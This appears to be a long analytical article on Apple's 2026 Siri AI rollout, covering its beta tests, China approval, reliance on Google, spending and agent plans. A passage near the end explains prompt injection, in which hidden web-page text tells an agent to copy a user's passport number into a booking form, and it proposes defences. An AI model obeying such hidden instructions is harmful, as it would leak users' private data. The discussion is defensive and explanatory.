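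The regulators then approved the service in stages. The cyberspace regulator announced in July that it had registered Apple Intelligence, according to Reuters, as quoted in 9to5Mac's *Apple reaches agreement with Chinese government on Apple Intelligence rollout*. ChinaTechNews.com's *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026) reported that by mid-October the industry ministry had issued permits for Apple to add two Alibaba models to iPhones.

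Apple planned a test version of Apple Intelligence for China for 4 November, with notification summaries and tools for rewriting and proofreading (Hüber, in *Qwen-Chatbot*). On 2 December, MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026) confirmed that the public version was due that month. It lacks Siri AI and the image generator, and its tools for generating text are limited. Chinese users will get notification summaries, which produced false headlines in 2024, before they get Siri AI, for which Apple has given no date.

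### What Apple promised and what it delivered

Where Siri AI is available, it has all three abilities that Apple announced in June 2024, at least on paper.

| Promised in June 2024 | Apple's example | In Siri AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal context | Find when Mom's flight lands | Delivered, and it worked in several hands-on tests |
| Onscreen awareness | Add a friend's new address to their contact card | Delivered, though other companies' apps need extra work by their developers |
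| Hundreds of actions in apps | Send Saturday's barbecue photos to Malia | Delivered for Apple's apps, and for others whose developers add support |
| Release over the following year | – | Released as a beta about 15 months late |

Apple also added features it had not promised in 2024. Siri AI has its own app, where people can return to old conversations. Siri also has a mode in the iPhone's camera and can write a draft from scratch.

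Siri AI depends on developers to add support for it to their apps. According to Apple, a developer has to describe an app's content in a standard format so that the phone can add it to the index Siri searches. Actions need a similar description, and the developer must also mark what each part of the screen represents before Siri can act on something the user is looking at. If someone keeps bookings in an app without this support, Siri AI can't find them, and the person may not know why. When Siri does find something in an app, it credits the app, so the user can quickly check the answer.

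### Tests of the summer betas

The most concrete test came from Wirth (2026), in *We Tried The New Siri Beta*, published by SlashGear on 30 June. Jordan Wirth used the first developer beta on an iPhone and an iPad, once both had cleared the waitlist and finished indexing their contents. He reported these results:

- Asked what his Japanese homework was, Siri translated a conversation with his tutor and worked it out.
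- Asked about something he had sold online, it gave the date and the price.
- Asked when he had bought a certain keyboard, it recognised the model in his photos and estimated a date.
- Asked whether he had been to the place that inspired the film *Spirited Away*, it showed his pictures of Jiufen in Taiwan.

These questions are harder than finding an email containing the word "flight". The homework question needed a translation as well as a search, and the last one needed knowledge from outside the phone. The keyboard answer is less convincing, because a photo shows that somebody had a keyboard by a certain day, not when they bought it.

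Wirth concluded that the assistant effectively matched the 2024 demonstration. He also encountered irrelevant answers, misunderstandings and bugs, but assumed that Apple would fix most or all of them by September. That was generous, given how long Apple had already been trying to make Siri reliable.

Four good answers are weak evidence of reliability. At the success rates Robby Walker gave in 2025, two-thirds to 80%, Siri would get four requests in a row right 20% to 41% of the time. Wirth also chose which results to describe. A tester would need 14 successes in a row, with no failures left out, to make a success rate of 80% look unlikely (0.8¹⁴ ≈ 4%).

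Federico Viticci of MacStories, who does much of his work with AI agents, was more critical. In *Siri AI and Apple’s Trickle-Up Strategy* (Viticci, 2026), published in July, he described spending his first couple of weeks trying to replace Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with Siri AI. He decided this was the wrong test. Siri AI was not an agent, it did not yet work with other companies' apps, and its models felt two years old to him.

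He did find it far better than the old Siri, though. It understood more complicated requests and could often handle several at once, such as setting multiple timers with one command. He also liked how it read out and summarised notifications. He expected it to be a great success and a serious threat to the free version of ChatGPT.

The most favourable account is *iOS 27’s new Siri delivers in every single way I’d hoped for* (Christoffel, 2026). After more than a month with the beta, Ryan Christoffel of 9to5Mac reported that it had all three improvements he most wanted. He called himself a casual user of AI who mostly uses it in place of web search, and guessed that this made him typical of iPhone owners. His needs may well be typical, but because he writes about Apple for a living, he probably knows better than most how to phrase a request to Siri. Engadget’s *iOS 27 preview* (Smith, 2026)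 was less enthusiastic and called the public beta "practical but plain", a description Ternus might welcome, since he argues for AI that goes unnoticed.

These verdicts conflict less than they seem to because they cover different uses. Wirth found chatting with Siri no different from chatting with Gemini or Claude, since it holds a conversation and provides sources. Viticci judged how well it handles long and difficult work. Someone who wants to know what their homework is can reasonably be happy with an assistant that would be useless for programming.

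### The review at release and the missing numbers

Viticci returned to Siri AI in *iOS and iPadOS 27* (Viticci, 2026), his long review for the September release. He called it "a breath of fresh air" but still thought its models were worse than the competition. He could not see it replacing ChatGPT for anything beyond a simple factual question. He found three advantages that no competitor can match: Siri AI is built into the device, it draws on personal context, and it works with the apps people already use. He now counted other companies' apps among these, which he had missed in July.

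He also asked whether Siri AI was passable only because Apple keeps these connections to itself, which is close to the European Commission's concern. His question also supports Ternus's argument that access to a person's data can make up for a weaker model, at least for everyday tasks.

Viticci published his review when the finished software came out, but the review takes over two hours to read, so he must have started it earlier and done most of his testing on the betas. It is therefore better evidence of how the software worked in late summer than of how it performed once the public started using Apple's servers.

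None of these writers gives a success rate or tests Siri AI, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on the same set of personal requests. Viticci wrote that Apple's models were "vastly behind" in benchmarks, but cited a Reddit post about a single score. Apple's published ratings compare its new models with its old ones, so they don't help a customer choose between assistants.

A fair comparison would be difficult but possible. Testers could fill several phones with the same invented emails, messages and appointments, connect each rival assistant to the accounts it supports, and count correct answers to a few hundred questions. They would need to count confident wrong answers separately, because giving a wrong flight time does more harm than admitting that the flight couldn't be found.

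Apple does not seem to have published how many people use Siri AI, how often they return to it or how satisfied they are. Ternus told ABC that people would use a new feature more and more because they liked it, but without such figures his prediction remains untested. The settlement over the delay, the waitlist and the curiosity of reviewers show that people wanted a better Siri, but not whether they like this one or keep using it.

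### What people notice and what they don't

Apple made Siri AI more noticeable than it had to by giving the assistant a new name and its own app, and by making people join a queue for it in the summer. The app keeps old conversations, which is useful because people can check what Siri told them. But it also encourages people to open Siri deliberately, much as they would ChatGPT, and this conflicts with the aim of AI that goes unnoticed.

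Some smaller features come closer to what Ternus described, because the user does not have to ask for them or know that a language model is involved. According to Apple's product page, Call Context can bring up a confirmation code from Mail when someone phones an airline. Messages and Mail can suggest adding an event to the calendar, and the phone checks grammar and spelling as people type.

They are also fairly safe to ignore, because each one shows its result before anything happens. The airline will reject a wrong code, a suggested event is added only if the user taps it, and the writer can decline a correction. They are much more like the underlined words in autocorrect than the rewritten headlines. Call Context is probably the best example so far of AI going unnoticed as intended, although Apple's description covers only what it is designed to do.

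Users are least likely to notice whether Siri AI runs on the phone or on a server, but the usage limits may change that. Someone who has never wondered where it runs could find out when a feature stops working after too many requests. Because the limit can vary with demand, a number of requests that is fine one day might be too many the next. If people start saving their requests for important questions, they will be more aware of AI than Ternus wants them to be.

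Under Apple's published usage terms, a feature that reaches its limit may become unavailable, or Apple may limit what it can do until the allowance resets. The terms don't require Apple to tell the user which has happened. If Siri AI stopped and explained why, the user would lose some time. Quietly giving poorer answers would be worse, because the user would have no reason to check them more carefully. Apple hasn't said it will do this, but it could easily rule it out.

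## The case for and against Apple's position since October 2026

When TIME published its interview in October, Siri AI had been in public use for a month. Critics could no longer complain that Apple had nothing to show, so they argued instead that Siri AI had arrived too late, that it relied on another company's technology, or that AI agents would soon make it outdated.

### Philosophy as an excuse for lateness

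Ternus and Joswiak tend to bring up unnoticed AI when someone suggests that Apple is behind, so it is easy to suspect that the philosophy is an excuse. Joswiak did this in June 2025, three months after Apple delayed the new Siri. Ternus did it with ABC the following March and again with Wired in October, in the interview that Blake describes.

The best reply is that Apple acted on the idea long before it fell behind in AI. Its keyboard and camera used machine learning in the background years before ChatGPT existed, so Ternus probably believes what he says. But that doesn't excuse Apple for delaying an assistant it had already advertised.

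The day after Apple announced Siri AI, Amanda Caswell (2026) suggested in *Apple spent years rebuilding Siri*, published in Tom's Guide, that the new assistant might be "too little too late" because ChatGPT and autonomous agents had changed what people want from AI. On this view, Apple lost more than 15 months building the assistant people had wanted in 2024.

Apple's usual defence of arriving late works well for folding phones. Someone who bought a competitor's model in 2022 may need a new phone by now and can choose Apple's. People may be slower to replace an assistant, because they would have to leave behind the habits and history they have built up over years of conversations with ChatGPT. Apple can answer that an iPhone often holds a much longer history, in a decade of messages and photographs, but this helps only if Siri AI uses that history well.

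The delay also held up hardware. According to *Apple's ideal AI device turns out to be the iPhone* (Popa, 2026), Apple had planned a home display since 2024 but kept it back until Siri worked. Apple announced the product, HomeView, in October 2026. Snell connects Apple's new interest in the home with weak sales of wearables, home products and accessories, so waiting for a better Siri delayed a new product in a part of the business that needed one.

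### Falling behind the frontier

In TIME, Andrew Chow objected that Apple's own models are far from the best, so the company could fall behind if superintelligent AI transforms industry and society. Apple's executives replied that they didn't intend to worry about this, according to iMagazine. Ternus has a better answer, which is that people would still use Apple devices to reach a superintelligence.

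Ternus's case depends mainly on Apple being able to keep buying a model close to the best. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compete with one another, and each has a reason to want a customer with more than 2.5 billion active devices. If that continues, Apple can stay somewhat behind the frontier and still do well. Its plan fails if one developer pulls far ahead and keeps its best model for its own products, or if the best AI is tied to another company's device.

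OpenAI is working on such a device. Popa summarises a September newsletter in which Mark Gurman of Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was close to launching a computer designed around AI. Gurman thought Ternus had no choice but to call the iPhone the ideal AI device, since Apple had no revolutionary new mobile product to show. Apple's planned glasses and its AirPods with cameras would also depend on the phone.

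Joswiak told TIME that Apple doesn't feel threatened by OpenAI's plans. But three months earlier, Apple had sued Tang Tan, OpenAI's chief hardware officer and a former Apple vice president, along with another former employee. Herrera reports that Apple accused them of taking trade secrets to OpenAI, which said it had "no interest in other companies' trade secrets". Paul Meade, another Apple vice president, had also left for OpenAI. The lawsuit suggests that Apple takes OpenAI's hardware more seriously than Joswiak admitted, though companies sue over trade secrets for many reasons.

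Apple has also given itself more room to spend. For years it aimed to become "net cash neutral", meaning it would hold about as much debt as cash. According to 东方财富网's *苹果财报会实录* (2026), a Chinese report and abridged transcript of the November earnings call, Apple has dropped that goal to stay flexible and gives priority to products and AI research. This would make it easier for Apple to buy or build a better model if its suppliers stopped selling one, though it doesn't answer Chow's objection.

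### Depending on Google

Joswiak's main argument for Apple is that it combines hardware, software and services better than anyone else. That argument is weaker when Apple buys in the models behind Siri. iMagazine says Apple sells its product as polished, private and made for ordinary people, while closing its technological gap through a partnership with Google. Gizmodo likes Apple's modest tone but still describes Apple's AI as largely dependent on Google's models.

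If Google ended the deal, four of Apple's five new models would probably keep working unless the contract forbids it, because they run on Apple's devices or on servers with Apple's chips. Apple would have to move the fifth, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, out of Google's data centres. It would also lose access to new Gemini models. Apple has used Gemini's answers to train its own models, so Siri AI would fall behind over a year or two, which would give Apple some time to find another supplier.

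Google has reasons to stay on good terms with Apple. It paid Apple $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Safari, Apple's web browser, according to court documents from the American antitrust case over search. That is about twenty times the reported annual price of the Gemini deal.

But Google also sells Gemini as a feature of Android phones, so it has little reason to help Siri surpass its own assistant. Ternus can fairly claim that Apple controls how Siri AI looks, what it can do on the phone and how it handles data. Apple has less control over how quickly Siri improves, and that pace may matter more to customers than who made the memory chips.

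### Agents that replace apps

Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management, an investor who spent years as an Apple analyst, worries about a nearer threat from personalised agents, which he calls "the biggest risk to the Apple ecosystem" (quoted in Prior, 2026, *Apple (NASDAQ*). He estimates that about 20 million people already rely on such agents and that the number could reach a billion within a few years.

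That would be a fiftyfold increase. If "a few years" means three, the number of users would have to double about every six months. ChatGPT reached roughly 800 million weekly users in under three years, so the forecast isn't absurd, but it is optimistic because people can try a chatbot without letting it use their bank card.

Ordering a taxi shows why Munster's worry makes sense. Today a customer opens an app from the App Store and taps a few buttons. An agent could take the request by voice, compare prices on several companies' websites and book the cheapest car. The customer would never open an app and might not care which make of phone passed on the request. Apple could lose App Store commissions and, more importantly, some of its hold on customers who stay with the iPhone because they know how it works.

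This is awkward for Ternus because the agent would be the kind of AI he argues for, one that people hardly have to think about. If people no longer notice how a task gets done, they may stop thinking about the iPhone too.

Apple's best reply is that an agent still needs a device and permission to read messages and use apps. Outside the European Union, Apple can largely decide who gets that permission on an iPhone. On the November call, Ternus added that the Mac was having its own AI moment, with the Mac mini and Mac Studio running private AI locally. If people buy Macs to run agents, Apple earns money even when another company makes the agent.

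Apple sold more Macs in fiscal 2026 than in any previous year. But Snell reports that Apple named the MacBook Pro and the cheap MacBook Neo as the main reasons, so agents probably explain only a small part of the growth. For the next few years, agents seem to threaten Apple's commissions and its control over the interface more than its iPhone sales.

### The defenders' case

Apple's defenders point out that many people are afraid of AI and distrust the companies that build it. Gizmodo compared Ternus's September keynote with other news from that week. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had written that AI had more than a ten per cent chance of wiping out humanity. The singer Sheryl Crow had pleaded with her followers to demand action from their leaders, and American lawmakers from both parties had called on Congress to rein in the race to superintelligence. Gizmodo thought that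 frightened people might prefer a company that presents AI as a tool for touching up photographs and getting walking directions.

That is probably good marketing, though people distrust AI companies for different reasons. People who fear that a company will read their mail have good reason to choose Apple's design, but those who fear the race to superintelligence have much less, because Apple pays Google, one of the leading competitors in that race.

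Carolina Milanesi, a longtime Apple analyst, told Herrera that Apple still reaches more consumers through hardware than any other brand. Apple can therefore put an assistant in front of people who would never look for one. Early testers also supported the argument from personal context, at least for everyday questions about homework or old purchases.

The strongest evidence for Apple's position is financial. After Apple's July results, Investing.com analyst Thomas Monteiro said the company kept generating cash without the massive AI spending of its peers (Fortune, 2026). On the earnings call, Tim Cook described running some requests on the device as "sort of a competitive weapon" (Fortune, 2026, in a separate report). When a request runs on the phone, the customer has already paid for the chip and pays for the electricity.

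The gap is clearest in capital spending, the money companies invest in lasting assets such as buildings and servers. These are rounded figures from the companies' accounts for 2025, the latest financial year that all five have finished:

| Company | Capital spending | Compared with Apple |
|---|---|---|
| Apple (year to September) | $13 billion | – |
| Meta | $72 billion | 6 times |
| Microsoft (year to June, including leases) | $88 billion | 7 times |
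| Alphabet | $91 billion | 7 times |
| Amazon | $130 billion | 10 times |

The other four companies all planned large increases for 2026. The comparison is rough, because Amazon's figure includes warehouses, and Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet rent much of their computing power to other companies. Apple pays to use Google's data centres, but those payments count as running costs, so they do not appear in the table.

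Apple can spend so little partly because of Google's heavy spending. The AI boom still raises some of Apple's costs, because data centres compete with phone makers for memory chips. Apple's commitments to buy parts and manufacturing rose by $33 billion between June and September, mostly because of memory prices, according to Snell.

Apple spends little on AI by choice, and it has the money to spend more if it changes its mind. It returned $28 billion to shareholders in the September quarter, more than twice its capital spending in all of fiscal 2025.

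### The market's cooling enthusiasm for AI

Monteiro also said in July that investors were growing more worried about free cash flow at other big technology companies. On 9 November, Prior said investors' enthusiasm for AI was cooling more broadly. Apple's shares were then up 26.2% for the year, the best performance among the Magnificent Seven, the nickname for America's biggest technology companies.

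Investors have become less enthusiastic about AI, which supports Apple's financial caution but does not show that AI is less useful than its developers believe. Internet shares collapsed in 2000, but the internet still transformed shopping, music and news. Chow's objection could prove right even if many AI companies lose money for years.

Apple's share price is also poor evidence about Siri AI. The quarter that Apple reported in November ended on 26 September, so the public could use the assistant for only 13 days of it, and only in English. In *AI*, the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that attributes much of the quarter's growth to higher prices. He adds that Apple's shares fell by as much as 4% after its forecast for the holiday quarter, which included lower margins because of memory costs.

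### Why Siri AI has no agent tools yet

AppleInsider reported on 3 November that Ternus wants Siri AI to offer agent tools, but not until Apple can be sure users understand the risks. According to 东方财富网's report on the earnings call, Apple plans to expand Siri AI step by step and will not rush to give autonomous agents permissions that it can't control.

The first risk comes from how much data an assistant can access. An iPhone normally keeps apps apart, so a game can't read the owner's email. Sullivan (2026), in *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence*, points out that an assistant needs deep access to this separated data to carry out tasks across apps. Once one program can read email, open notes and send messages, anyone who tricks it may be able to do the same.

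Prompt injection is one way to mislead an AI agent. Email is an obvious route, but web pages may be worse, because an agent might read dozens for a single task. A page's owner can hide text by making it the same colour as the background. A person would see an ordinary hotel listing, but the model would also receive an instruction to copy a passport number from the user's notes into the booking form.

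Even rare attacks matter at Apple's scale. Suppose that an agent reads ten pages a day for each user, that one page in a million contains an attack, and that one attack in a hundred succeeds. These rates are invented, but they show the effect of size:

| Users | Pages read per day | Attacks per day | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 million | 1 | One every 100 days |
| 100 million | 1 billion | 1,000 | 10 a day |

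A start-up could run the smaller service for months without a known victim, while Apple would have ten victims every day. Attackers would probably also try harder because so many people used Apple's product. So Apple has a good reason to move more slowly than a small company, even with equally good software.

Agents can also do harm when no one attacks them. If an agent buys the wrong plane ticket, the user, the airline and the company that provides the agent may disagree about who should pay.

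Ternus is right to wait, but the condition he gave is odd, because even users who fully understand prompt injection can't see hidden text. Understanding helps them decide what to let an agent do, but Apple's engineers have to provide the protection. For instance, one model could read web pages without access to personal data and pass only a price or a time to a second model that can act. The phone could also ask for confirmation before the agent pays or sends anything. That would make the AI more noticeable, but few people would object to confirming a payment.

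His condition is also hard to test. Apple could decide that users understand the risks once they tap through a welcome screen, or it could cite their ignorance to explain a delay of several years. A published success rate against attacks would be a better standard.

### The push for a faster plan

Within days of these cautious statements, however, Bloomberg reported that Ternus had used a private meeting to press Craig Federighi for a more ambitious AI plan, according to Levytam's (2026) summary of 8 November, *Ternus Reportedly Urges Federighi to Accelerate Apple's AI Plans*. Prior's account of the same report describes Ternus as frustrated with the company's pace. Chawake (2026) writes in *Apple CEO reportedly wants an agentic Siri, and he wants it fast* that Apple could give Siri agent abilities as early as 2027.

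Much of this is compatible with what Ternus had said in public. He had never ruled out agents, and a chief executive can reasonably tell engineers to work faster while refusing to release anything unsafe. His frustration is harder to reconcile with what he told Wired about Apple's place in AI: "I really like where we're at." He may have meant that he liked the strategy and not the speed, but readers of the interview were unlikely to guess that he was impatient.

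The target of 2027 could also conflict with his condition for releasing agents. Apple can set a date for finishing software, but not for when customers will understand its risks or when engineers will find a reliable defence against hidden instructions. In 2024 Apple advertised Siri features assuming its engineers would finish them in time. Missing an internal target does less damage than failing to deliver advertised features, because it doesn't break a promise to customers.

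The report warrants some caution because it describes a private meeting that few people could have attended, and because Ternus benefits if investors believe he is pushing hard on AI. According to iMagazine, the TIME article said that he had spent most of his first weeks as chief executive on design, including several days a week in the studio. Both accounts can be true, but only the second would worry critics who think Apple neglects AI.

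Bloomberg also reported that Mike Rockwell, who took over Siri after the 2025 delay, was seriously considering leaving Apple. If he left, Prior writes, most of his responsibility would pass to Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, and Sebastien Marineau, one of Federighi's deputies. Apple does not appear to have announced his departure by early December. Losing him would be a setback, because he has led Siri's rebuilding and agents would be its next big change.

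Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, wants a much bigger change. He wrote that Apple "really should redo its entire software team" with people who are used to "software factories", meaning teams that use AI to write much of their code. Faster coding might help, but it would not have made the first version of the new Siri ready for customers, because that version failed on design and reliability.

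Apple has already started on some of the next steps. In early November it opened Siri to developers for new integrations and testing, and Prior expects the App Store to accept the resulting apps in spring 2027. The site that published Levytam's article also reported that Apple is giving the engineers working on iOS 28 more time to build new features. That could be a sensible response to what happened in 2024, although it conflicts a little with a demand for speed.

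The same site reported that Apple is developing a "memory graph" to improve Siri AI's use of personal context. In computing, a graph is a set of items joined by links. Apple's version might link Anna to her address, her birthday and Friday's flight. Siri then wouldn't need to search the whole mailbox for each question, and with fewer steps it would have fewer chances to make a mistake.

However, a wrong link in the graph could cause errors in every later answer that relied on it. If Siri connected "Mom" with the wrong contact, it might keep looking up the wrong person's flights, and the user might not discover why. Siri might also keep facts from an email after the user deleted it. Apple could address both problems by letting people read, correct and erase what the graph contains.
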